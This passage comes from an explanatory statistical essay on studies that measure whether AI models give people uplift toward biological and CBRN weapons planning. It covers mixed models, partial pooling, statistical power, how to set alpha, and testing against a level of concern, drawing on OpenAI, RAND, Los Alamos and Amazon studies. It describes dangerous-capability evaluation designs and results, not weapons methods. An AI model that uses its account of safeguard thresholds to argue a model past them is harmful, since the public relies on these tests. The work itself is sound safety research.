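- Mᵢ is 1 if participant i had the AI model and 0 otherwise.
- dⱼ is the gain from the AI model at stage j.
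- pᵢ is how far participant i tends to be above or below average on every stage.
- gₖ is how generous grader k is compared with the other graders.
- eᵢⱼₖ is everything else, such as luck on that particular answer.

The equation is "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. The stage averages are fixed effects, which researchers estimate individually. The participant and grader terms are random effects. Researchers assume their values come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimate its width.

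The participant term accounts for repeated scores from the same person. OpenAI's 50 experts produced 250 accuracy scores, which contain less information than scores from 250 different people would. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each person's scores correlate at r = 0.3 between stages. Treating the 250 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.25 points for the overall gain, when the true figure is 0.38. A one-sided test at 0.05 would then give a false positive about 13% of the time for a model that provides no uplift, and about 21% of the time if r were 0.8.

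The participant term splits the variance of 4 into 1.2 for lasting differences between people and 2.8 for everything else. The correlation of 0.3 is the share of the variance due to those lasting differences (1.2 ÷ 4). If everyone completes every stage and the graders are equally generous, the mixed model gives the same overall gain and the same t as a test on each participant's average score. The mixed model is more useful when the data don't meet these conditions, for instance because some people skipped a stage.

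The grader term matters if graders did not split the work evenly between the arms. Suppose one of two graders is a point harsher than the other, and grades 15 of the 25 model-assisted plans but only 10 of the 25 internet-only plans. That alone would lower the measured gain by 0.2 points. To estimate harshness well, researchers need some plans that more than one person has scored independently. OpenAI's second expert only confirmed the first one's scores, so the term would be of little use there. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), an experiment on reading poems with AI help, two expert graders both scored the answers of 70 participants (17.5% of the sample) and agreed 85.4% of the time on one of the measures. The researchers preregistered a mixed model with a random effect for each participant.

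### Pulling noisy stages towards the overall gain

Researchers can estimate the stage gains, dⱼ, in three ways. With complete pooling, they assume that the gain is the same at every stage. With no pooling, they estimate each stage's gain from that stage's scores alone. With partial pooling, they treat the gains as draws from a bell curve around an overall gain, and estimate each one partly from its own stage's scores and partly from the other stages' scores.

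pooled gain = overall gain + w × (stage's own estimate − overall gain)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true gains across stages, and s is the standard error of a stage's estimate, excluding errors that affect all stages alike. If a stage's estimate is noisy, s is large, w is small and the estimate moves most of the way to the overall gain. If the true gains differ widely between stages, τ is large and the estimates hardly move.

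This example reuses the five invented p-values from the earlier comparison of corrections. With 25 people per arm, a standard deviation of 2 and r = 0.3, they correspond to the gains in the table, which average 1.03 points. Stage-specific noise has a variance of 2.8 × (1/25 + 1/25) = 0.224. If τ is 0.5 points, w is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.224), or 0.53, so each estimate moves about halfway to 1.03.

| Stage | Gain estimated alone | One-sided p-value | Significant after Bonferroni | Partially pooled gain | Probability that the gain is above zero |
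|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.020 | No | 1.10 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.006 | Yes | 1.23 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.300 | No | 0.64 | 90.8% |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.011 | No | 1.17 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.045 | No | 0.99 | 98.0% |

The probabilities in the last column come from a Bayesian analysis, which starts from assumptions about plausible gains, called priors, and updates them with the data. This analysis assumes that any overall gain was equally plausible beforehand. Unlike p-values, the probabilities describe the gain directly, but they are only as reliable as the priors.

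With the Bonferroni correction, the researcher would report uplift only at stage 2. With partial pooling, they would report that the model very probably helps at four stages and probably helps at stage 3. Stage 1 has a weak result by itself, but good results at stages 2, 4 and 5 make it more believable. Partial pooling also lowers the largest gain from 1.42 to 1.23 points, which is usually sensible because the best result is likely to be partly due to good luck. The Bonferroni correction makes that gain harder to call significant but leaves its size at 1.42.

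### How far partial pooling replaces a correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) make the best-known case for this approach in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. They think the usual corrections solve the wrong problem, because an effect is rarely exactly zero, and that researchers should worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. Partial pooling reduces both errors. When groups seem similar, it pulls their estimates together so strongly that few differences between them remain significant.

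Gelman and colleagues tested partial pooling with simulations based on an older study of exam coaching in eight schools. That study's estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18 points. Partial pooling narrowed the range to between 5 and 11 points. They then simulated 1,000 studies in which the true effects differed only slightly between schools, and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each. Separate estimates without a multiple-comparison correction gave at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With partial pooling, 5% of the studies had at least one significant difference, and 89% of those differences were in the right direction.

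But these comparisons are between schools, whereas an uplift study compares each stage with zero. Partial pooling moves the stage estimates towards one another, not towards zero. If the participants given a useless model happen to be stronger, their scores will be higher at every stage, and pooling won't correct for that. In the invented study, with τ set at 0.5, about 10% of studies of a useless model would find a probability of uplift above 95% for at least one stage. That is lower than the 19% for five uncorrected tests but higher than the 4.5% for Bonferroni.

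Gelman and colleagues could reply that no AI model has an effect of exactly zero at every stage. But they accept that a correction "may not be such a bad idea" when true effects are tiny. Their example is a survey in which very attractive parents had more daughters, which was one of about 20 comparisons the researcher could have made. An AI model that barely improves on a web search would be a similar case. The argument for skipping corrections is therefore stronger when researchers already have good reason to expect some uplift and want to know where it is.

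### Novices on eight sets of biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* combined results from eight benchmarks into a single estimate of uplift. Ten people, mostly from backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between the internet-only arm and the model arm. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer coding and design tasks, and each typically did one task in one arm. People in the model arm could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

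In the alternating design, each person works both with and without a model, so the participant term pᵢ is in both sets of scores and cancels out of the comparison. Differences in ability among the ten people therefore matter much less than they would in separate arms, although ten is still a small number from which to generalise.

The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. With a baseline of 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with a model. The odds ratio exceeds the ratio of accuracies by much more when people already do well. If half of the internet-only answers had been correct, the same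 odds ratio would mean an accuracy of 81% with a model, only 1.6 times as high.

The paper does not give the equation behind the 4.16, so readers cannot tell how much each benchmark counted. This could matter because the largest benchmark had 60 questions, while the smallest, Long-Form Virology, was a single long task. The average score on the largest was 0.277 with models and 0.051 without, but on Long-Form Virology it was slightly lower with models (0.534) than without (0.582). For its separate analysis of how participants worked and wrote, the paper describes mixed models with terms for participants and questions, and it weights every benchmark equally in the overall results.

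Very little of this scoring resembles expert grading of plans. Most questions had fixed answers that the researchers could check against a key. Long-Form Virology is the closest to a written plan and had a rubric. However, the participants' instructions for one part left out a section worth three of the ten criteria, so the researchers scored that part on the other seven. The task may also have shown no uplift because both arms received the key scientific paper for it. The 4.16 is good evidence that models helped novices answer hard questions, but it does not measure the gain an expert grader would find in a plan.

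### Two summaries of one laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices worked on five harmless laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Staff who didn't know which arm each novice was in checked the products and measurements against set criteria, rather than grading plans. The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. The completion rates given earlier, 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, correspond to four of 77 people and five of 76. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

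Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian mixed model to the results of all five tasks, with a term for each participant's skill and partial pooling across tasks. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true value lies in this interval with 95% probability if the assumptions of the analysis are right. They put the probability of any uplift at 85.5%.

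One summary seems to show slight harm and the other a modest benefit, mainly because they use different amounts of data. The primary outcome depends on nine people. The published rates imply 150 successes on individual tasks in the model arm and 129 in the internet-only arm:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 1.79 |
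| 3 | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 1.65 |

Someone who succeeded at two core tasks and failed the third counts as a failure in the primary outcome, but the mixed model also uses the two successes. Task 3 was a core task and the only task on which the model arm did worse, so it lowered that arm's result on the primary outcome. The mixed model estimates everyone's chances of completing the core tasks partly from their other results, so it gives a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing them, although fewer people in the model arm actually did.

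The 1.42 is also larger than the gain of about 1.15 from adding up successes, partly because the easy tasks account for most of the successes but leave little room for improvement. When 78% already succeed, the ratio of success rates cannot exceed 1.29. A model based on odds has no such limit, and for difficult tasks an odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates.

The two intervals overlap almost entirely, and both include 1, so the two analyses do not contradict each other. The first analysis is inconclusive about finishing the sequence, and the second gives weak evidence of a modest benefit on single tasks. Quoting "1.4-fold uplift" without the interval would overstate what the trial found.

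The researchers did not correct the tests of individual tasks for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task a separate skill. The p-value for Task 2 was 0.059, or 0.025 among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Neither p-value is low enough to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for the four tasks they had named as secondary outcomes.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the model arm. These comparisons are far from independent, because a person who drops out of a task early misses all its later steps. A separate statistical analysis of how far people got on each task gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that there was a benefit.

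### Assumptions that can change the result

Partial pooling requires the stages to be similar enough for one to be informative about another. In the invented example, the conclusion about stage 3 depends heavily on τ:

| Standard deviation of true gains (τ) | Pooled gain at stage 3 | Probability that it is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all stages the same) | 1.03 | 99.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 98.0% |
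| 0.5 | 0.64 | 90.8% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 79% |
| No pooling | 0.30 | 70% |

Researchers normally estimate τ from the data, but five stages are too few to do this well. The invented gains vary about as much as they would by chance if τ were 0, but they would also vary this little about one time in five if τ were 0.5. The prior for τ therefore has a lot of influence on the results.

For safety, the worrying case is a model that helps a great deal at just one stage. If the estimated gains are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points, their spread suggests a τ of about 0.76. Partial pooling then reduces the 2-point gain to about 1.55 and raises the others to about 0.1. If the 2-point gain is real, the analysis understates it. A researcher who has a reason to expect a stage to differ, such as the model refusing to help with it, should include that in the equation.

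The estimate also depends on the prior for the overall gain. The example treated all gains as equally plausible beforehand. A sceptic might instead use a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which would reduce the estimated overall gain from 1.03 to 0.58. Both priors are defensible, so researchers should report results under more than one.

The equation above also treats a rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 8 to 9, which is doubtful for an accuracy score that one missed step can sharply reduce. Ordinal models avoid this assumption by using only the order of the scores. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* used ordinal models for participants' ratings of their own experience but ordinary mixed models for the graded answers.

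These decisions give researchers as much room for selective choices as a list of separate tests does. In the laboratory trial, the researchers added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished. They disclosed this, published their code and compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. This is fairer than picking the version with the largest uplift. Versions with a term for individual skill predicted much better than those without one (scores of about −310 against −364, where higher is better). Partial pooling across tasks barely improved the predictions (−309.0 against −310.8), so the data gave little reason to prefer it. All four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, although their estimates for individual tasks differed.

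None of this removes the effect of deciding to pool after seeing an inconclusive primary result. A mixed-model reanalysis of OpenAI's scores today would have the same problem, because the analyst would already know from footnote C that total accuracy was significant.

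## How often small studies miss real uplift, and what a miss costs

A mixed model makes better use of the scores researchers have, but it cannot make up for too few participants. When a small study finds no significant uplift, either the AI model gives none or the study missed it. Which is more likely depends partly on the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

### Power with 25 people per arm

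In the earlier invented study, with 25 people per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, a true gain of 1 point is an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect it only slightly more than half the time, and a test at a stricter level would usually miss it.

| Alpha | Power with 25 per arm | People per arm for 80% power | Effect that 25 per arm would detect 80% of the time | Probability of uplift after a non-significant result |
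|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% | 51 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 0.005 | 19% | 96 | 1.00 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 8% | 127 | 1.17 | 48% |

The last column is for a reader who initially thought an effect of 0.5 and no effect were equally likely. At an alpha of 0.001, the Bonferroni threshold for 50 tests, a non-significant result should barely change that reader's mind. If the study had 95% power at an alpha of 0.05, a non-significant result would lower the reader's probability of uplift from 50% to 5%.

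The approximate number of people needed per arm is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, z₁ is the z-score for alpha (1.645 for a one-sided 0.05) and z₂ is the z-score for power (0.842 for 80%). For d = 0.5, the formula gives 49.5 people per group, and a t-test needs one or two more. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

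Low power also exaggerates the effects a study does find. When the true gain is 1 point, results that are significant at an alpha of 0.05 average about 1.4 points, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. At an alpha of 0.001, the average is about 2 points.

### What researchers concede about their sample sizes

OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect "only very large effect sizes". It didn't recruit more because of the cost, the time, and the number of people who would learn more about biological threats. Each run of the study adds to that number, as do other developers' studies, so OpenAI tried to expose as few people as it could without spoiling the study. It planned to use the results to calculate sample sizes for later versions.

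Mouton and colleagues estimated that RAND's 12 teams were enough to detect a change in viability of about 1.0 point, and that detecting the observed difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Both figures look too low. The published scores give a standard error of 0.46 points, so 1.0 is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant in a two-sided test. The study would have missed a true gain of that size about half the time, and it had 80% power only for true gains of about 1.4 points or more. RAND would have needed about 16 times as many teams, or nearly 200, for an observed difference of 0.22 to be significant, and about 400 teams for 80% power to detect a true gain of that size.

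Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but they also listed as a key finding that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' capabilities as assistants. The comparison between arms is too imprecise to establish this. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which is better evidence, but only for teams like these with seven weeks to work.

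Besides recruiting more teams, a study can make real uplift easier to detect by reducing the variation between teams. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably affected scores much more than access to a model did. They suggested standardising the teams' skills and giving every team the same background information. If that halved the standard deviation of scores, it would help as much as recruiting four times as many teams.

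Even a carefully planned trial can be underpowered if fewer participants complete the tasks than expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial designed for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same arms. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few completions, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. Reaching 80% power to detect the smaller effect would take more than 300 novices per arm, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

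Small samples are enough to detect very large uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the average score on one coding task was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. But a study that could detect only effects this large shouldn't be treated as evidence against smaller ones.

### A pilot study that argued against significance testing

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues argued that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, which newer models have since replaced. The p-values below come from applying Fisher's exact test to the published results.

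| Outcome | Internet only | Internet plus ChatGPT | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

With five people per arm, the result would have been significant only if at least four more people had succeeded in one arm than in the other. If the true success rates on the first attempt were 20% and 60%, a study of this size would find a significant difference about 14% of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the uplift.

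Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and uplift is too hard to measure. They would rather researchers record which mistakes people make at each step and how they use the model. While preparing the pilot, for example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Observations like this can suggest safeguards, such as having a model refuse to explain how to operate certain equipment.

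Ten-person studies are useful for observing mechanisms, but this does not replace comparing study arms, because people can visibly benefit from a model and still do no better than they would have with a search engine. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. Developers, however, must decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

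The paper also proposes a rule of thumb for the minimum number of people in the model arm, which is one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the arm should have at least 100 people. The rule reflects the fact that a persistent attacker can benefit from help that rarely works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker has a 1% chance of quitting after each failure, the attacker eventually succeeds about half the time. But if 100 people each make one attempt, there is only a 63% chance that any of them succeeds, and it would take about 300 people to raise that to 95%. Researchers would still need to know how often people succeed without the model.

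### Choosing alpha by the cost of errors

OpenAI wrote that in evaluations of model risk, "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives", because they make a tripwire less reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues agree, and argue that uplift studies should put avoiding false negatives ahead of avoiding false positives, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioural science. A developer can later remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but cannot take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them.

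Decision theory turns this argument into a calculation. If a significant result leads to safeguards and any other result leads to none, the expected loss from errors is:

expected loss = (1 − π) × alpha × F + π × (1 − power) × M

- π is the probability, before the study, that the model gives uplift of the size in question.
- F is the cost of a false alarm.
- M is the cost of a miss.

Suppose the probability of real uplift, π, is 20%, and the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss. For a study with 25 people per arm and a possible effect of 0.5, an alpha of 0.05 gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.46 × 10, or about 0.96. An alpha of 0.005 raises the expected loss to 1.62. Under these assumptions, the developer would do better to skip the study and add the safeguards anyway, for an expected loss of 0.8.

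A more lenient alpha makes the study worthwhile. At 0.20, power rises to 82% and the expected loss falls to about 0.52. The best alpha is about 0.36, with a loss of about 0.45. It is the point at which a result exactly on the threshold makes an alarm and no alarm equally costly on average. For scores that follow a bell curve, the threshold as a z-score is:

z = δ/2 + ln(R)/δ, where R = (1 − π)F / (πM)

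Here δ is the average z-score when the uplift is real, which is 1.77 in this study. The best alpha changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Probability of uplift before the study | Miss costs the same as a false alarm | Miss costs 10 times as much | Miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

The usual alpha of 0.05 is about right for someone who thinks uplift has a 20% chance and considers a false alarm and a miss equally bad. An alpha of 0.83 means reporting uplift unless the model arm does noticeably worse than the control arm, so the study would hardly affect the decision.

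A larger study avoids much of this trade-off. With 100 people per arm, a prior probability of 20% and a miss that is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best alpha is about 0.07 and the expected loss falls to about 0.1.

### The case for a strict alpha

Kelly and colleagues justify their alpha of 0.005 by arguing that false positives in a new field set bad precedents. False positives accumulate as developers test more models. The table shows the average results for 100 models, of which 20 give uplift of 0.5 standard deviations and 80 give none, with 25 people per arm in each study.

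| Alpha | False alarms | Models with uplift detected | Models with uplift missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.36 | 29 | 18 | 2 |

At 0.36, more than half of the 47 alarms are false. The expected-loss formula already includes these false alarms, and 0.36 is still the best of the three if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The objection is stronger if each false alarm does more harm as their number grows, for example because developers and regulators begin to ignore alarms.

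The numbers in the formula are also open to dispute. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm from missing uplift, especially when someone with a better plan would still have to get past laboratory work and other obstacles to carry out an attack. A false alarm harms the developer through delays and lost customers, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss, so a developer that considered only its own losses would choose too strict an alpha.

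Prior probabilities are no easier to agree on. Forecasters expected models to more than double completion rates in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, but the models did not. On computer-based tasks, however, novices made large gains. Someone could reasonably base a prediction about the next model on either result. People who choose π and M after seeing the p-value can justify almost any verdict, so they should fix both in advance.

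Part of the disagreement comes from using one alpha both to support causal claims and to decide on precautions. The guidelines from Kelly and colleagues cover trials of AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and address how much evidence researchers need before making a causal claim. A developer deciding on precautions can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Kelly and colleagues also want researchers to report exact p-values and to replace "significant" and "non-significant" with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong". A developer could then treat a suggestive result as a reason for caution without claiming to have proved uplift.

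### Whether follow-up studies are the answer

A two-stage design can use a lenient test first and a strict one later. Suppose the first study has 25 people per arm and an alpha of 0.20. If the result is significant, the developer adds safeguards provisionally and repeats the study with 100 new people per arm and an alpha of 0.05. A model with no effect would give significant results in both studies 1% of the time (0.20 × 0.05), while a model with an effect of 0.5 would do so about 80% of the time (0.82 × 0.97).

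A single study with the same error rates would need 82 people per arm, or 164 in total. If one model in five gives uplift, the two-stage design needs about 115 people on average, because most models that give no uplift never reach the larger study. It also exposes fewer people to hazardous information as a result.

A second study corrects most of the false alarms, provided the developer keeps the safeguards in place until the result is in. It doesn't help with the 18% of models with real uplift that the first study misses, because a follow-up happens only after an alarm. The second study also has to be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first one found. Kelly and colleagues report that effects in replications in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half the original size.

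Speed is a harder problem, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time a follow-up confirms an alarm. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in the summer of 2025, while the laboratory trial with 153 novices was under way, and the researchers gave both to the model arm. Their paper appeared six months after the trial ended. A confirmed result would still be informative about similar and more capable models, but a negative result would offer little reassurance about a newer one.

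Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend running one or many large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, and using them to design benchmarks that developers can apply to every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, with human trials reserved for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold. Either plan needs good human data, because errors in the data would carry over into the predictions. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful uplift, but four give no sample size and only one has public data. Two of Anthropic's had eight and ten people per arm, so a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would have less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

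### The recommendation of 95% power

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruit enough people to detect it with at least 95% power at an alpha of 0.05. For an effect of 0.5 and a one-sided test, that takes 88 people per arm and makes misses and false alarms equally likely, at 5% each. Researchers usually accept 5% false alarms and 20% misses, which takes about 50 people per arm. With the same number of people, they could fully reverse those priorities and accept 20% false alarms and 5% misses.

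Vaccaro and colleagues advise lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They want researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. If OpenAI had done this for total accuracy and each stage, readers could have applied their own significance threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose that national AI safety institutes host confidential preregistration and review the methods before data collection begins.

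Under Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, the required sample size depends heavily on the size of the effect that researchers choose to look for. Their example is a fivefold improvement, which a very small study could detect. But on OpenAI's ten-point scale, a fivefold improvement is impossible if the internet-only arm averages more than 2, and a study designed to detect one that large could easily miss a doubling.

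## Testing uplift against a level of concern instead of zero

OpenAI and RAND both tested uplift against zero, so a significant result would have shown only that the model helped at all. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether it helps enough to matter. The level of concern is the amount of uplift that someone has judged large enough to matter, and researchers can test against it with the same arithmetic they use for zero.

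### Some uplift, but how much?

OpenAI's experts scored 0.88 points higher on average accuracy with GPT-4. Suppose the standard deviation was 1.5 points (an invented figure, since OpenAI published none) and the level of concern is 1.0 point. With 25 people per arm, the standard error is 1.5 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or 0.42 points. Three one-sided tests are then possible, each with a different starting assumption:

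| Starting assumption | t | p-value | Result at an alpha of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives no uplift | 2.07 | 0.02 | Rejected, so there is some uplift |
| Uplift is 1.0 or less | −0.28 | 0.61 | Not rejected, so uplift may be below the level |
| Uplift is 1.0 or more | −0.28 | 0.39 | Not rejected, so uplift may be above the level |

The t in the last two rows is (0.88 − 1.0) ÷ 0.42. A 90% confidence interval gives all three results. It is 0.88 ± 1.68 × 0.42, or about 0.17 to 1.59 points, which excludes zero but includes 1.0. The level is 90% because that leaves 5% at each end, which matches a one-sided test with an alpha of 0.05.

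In this study, an observed gain of at least 1.71 points would show that uplift exceeds the level of concern, and a gain of 0.29 or less would show that it is below that level. A gain between those values would not settle whether uplift is above or below the level, even though any gain above 0.71 would be significantly different from zero.

More participants would narrow the undecided range, but a true gain just under 1.0 would take an impractical number to distinguish from 1.0. If GPT-4 truly added nothing, a study of this size would show that uplift was below 1.0 about 75% of the time. If it added half a point, the figure would be 31%, and raising it to 80% would take about 112 people per arm. If it added 0.88 points, reaching 80% would take about 1,900 per arm.

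### Equivalence testing

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers with a non-significant result to run an equivalence test before they claim safety. This test checks whether two arms are practically the same. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The researchers choose a margin, such as 1 point in either direction. One null hypothesis is then that the model lowers scores by at least 1 point, and the other is that it raises them by at least 1 point. The researchers can claim equivalence only if they reject both hypotheses, so the result depends on the larger p-value.

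This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie within the margin. *WitnessGym* (2026) applies the rule to test whether AI judges can tell real software bugs from planted ones. Chance accuracy is 0.50, and the margin runs from 0.45 to 0.55. One judge's interval reached 0.5525 on a supplementary measure, so the paper does not claim equivalence for that measure.

Usually only the upper limit matters for uplift, because a model that makes attackers much worse at planning doesn't call for safeguards. Researchers can then drop the test against the lower limit and test only whether uplift is below the level of concern.

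RAND's result looks more informative when tested against a level of concern instead of zero. On a nine-point scale, viability was 0.22 points lower with a model than without, with a standard error of 0.46, so the upper limit of the 90% interval for uplift is about 0.6 points. If RAND had set a level of concern of 1.0 point beforehand, it could have claimed that the two models' average uplift in viability was below that level. It could not have claimed this for model A's effect on operational feasibility, where the upper limit is about 1.9 points.

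The level of concern, or margin, needs to be set beforehand, because anyone who picks it after seeing the intervals can choose how many effects pass. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment on hiring, found four of five effects equivalent to zero with its preregistered margin of 0.05. With a margin of 0.03, only two of these would have passed, and the other two would have missed by less than 0.003. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore calls margins taken from the data "exclusion bounds", which rule out effects of at least that size but do not establish that smaller effects are negligible. The 0.6 points for RAND's study is a bound of this kind.

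Reporting the bound is useful even when nobody has agreed on a level of concern. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 paired trials, reports the tightest margin its data support and leaves readers to judge whether an effect that small matters. An uplift study could do the same by publishing the upper limit on uplift for each score.

### How the starting assumption decides whom a correction protects

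Statistical tests make it hard to reject the researchers' starting assumption, and a stricter alpha makes it harder still. A Bonferroni correction therefore makes uplift harder to report if the starting assumption is zero uplift, but harder to rule out if the starting assumption is uplift at or above the level of concern. The table continues the example with a level of concern of 1.0.

| Alpha | Smallest observed gain that shows uplift above the level | Largest observed gain that shows uplift below the level |
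|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (one test) | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 (corrected for five tests) | 2.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.001 (corrected for 50 tests) | 2.39 | −0.39 |

The correction protects the developer from false alarms if researchers presume that uplift is below the level of concern, and it protects the public from false claims of safety if they presume that uplift is above it. In the second case, with an alpha of 0.01, the model arm would have to do slightly worse than the internet-only arm before the developer could call the model safe.

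A small study benefits the developer when safety is the starting assumption, because it will rarely detect uplift. If the starting assumption is uplift, the developer has a reason to recruit more people, since a small study will rarely clear the model. The drawback is that harmless models can also fail the test. In the example, a model with no effect would fail a quarter of the time at an alpha of 0.05, and about half the time at 0.01.

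A reversed test needs no correction if the claim is that uplift is below the level at all five stages, for the same reason that a claim of uplift at every stage needs none. It does need one if the developer can pick whichever result passes. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) needs a correction because it searches 22 threshold settings for each combination of model route and safeguard. A setting passes only if an upper confidence bound on a measured rate is at or below a fixed level. The bound includes a Bonferroni correction for all the combinations and settings, which makes passing harder.

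### Amazon's exceedance study

The largest trial to test uplift against a level of concern comes from Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026, evaluates an unnamed pre-release model for uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

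The study had 527 red teams, each apparently one person. (The group sizes in its results table add up to 531, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Participants had limited training in the relevant science, and the researchers placed them in one of three arms:

- The crossover arm wrote a plan with only the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- The control arm wrote a plan with only the internet.
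- The treatment arm wrote a plan with the model.

Each arm had 35 to 49 members in each domain. The design separates two effects. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written with the model and all first-day plans written without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the crossover arm's plans from the first day to the second.

In the revisionist comparison, extra time and a fresh look may account for some of the improvement, because no arm revised its plans without the model. First-day sessions lasted six hours, and the crossover arm got another four hours on the second day.

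The 67 expert graders did not know which plans involved the model, and facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed its use. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan. An adjudicator joined when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 points on a percentage scale.

For generative uplift, the researchers used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney U-test in OpenAI's study. For revisionist uplift, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the changes in people's scores by size, ignoring direction, and then compares the ranks of the improvements with those of the declines. A metric counted as showing material uplift if it met two conditions in both comparisons:

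1. The difference was significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction.
2. The observed gain was at least 10% of the metric's range, which is 1 point on the 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability.

One qualifying metric was enough for a domain to exceed the criterion.

| Domain | Material uplift | Further findings |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | Operational uplift when revising plans, no technical uplift |
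| Biological | No | The least uplift of the four |
| Radiological | Yes | Mainly technical uplift when writing plans from scratch |
| Nuclear | No | |

Amazon then added training data to counter the radiological uplift and updated its content moderation. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

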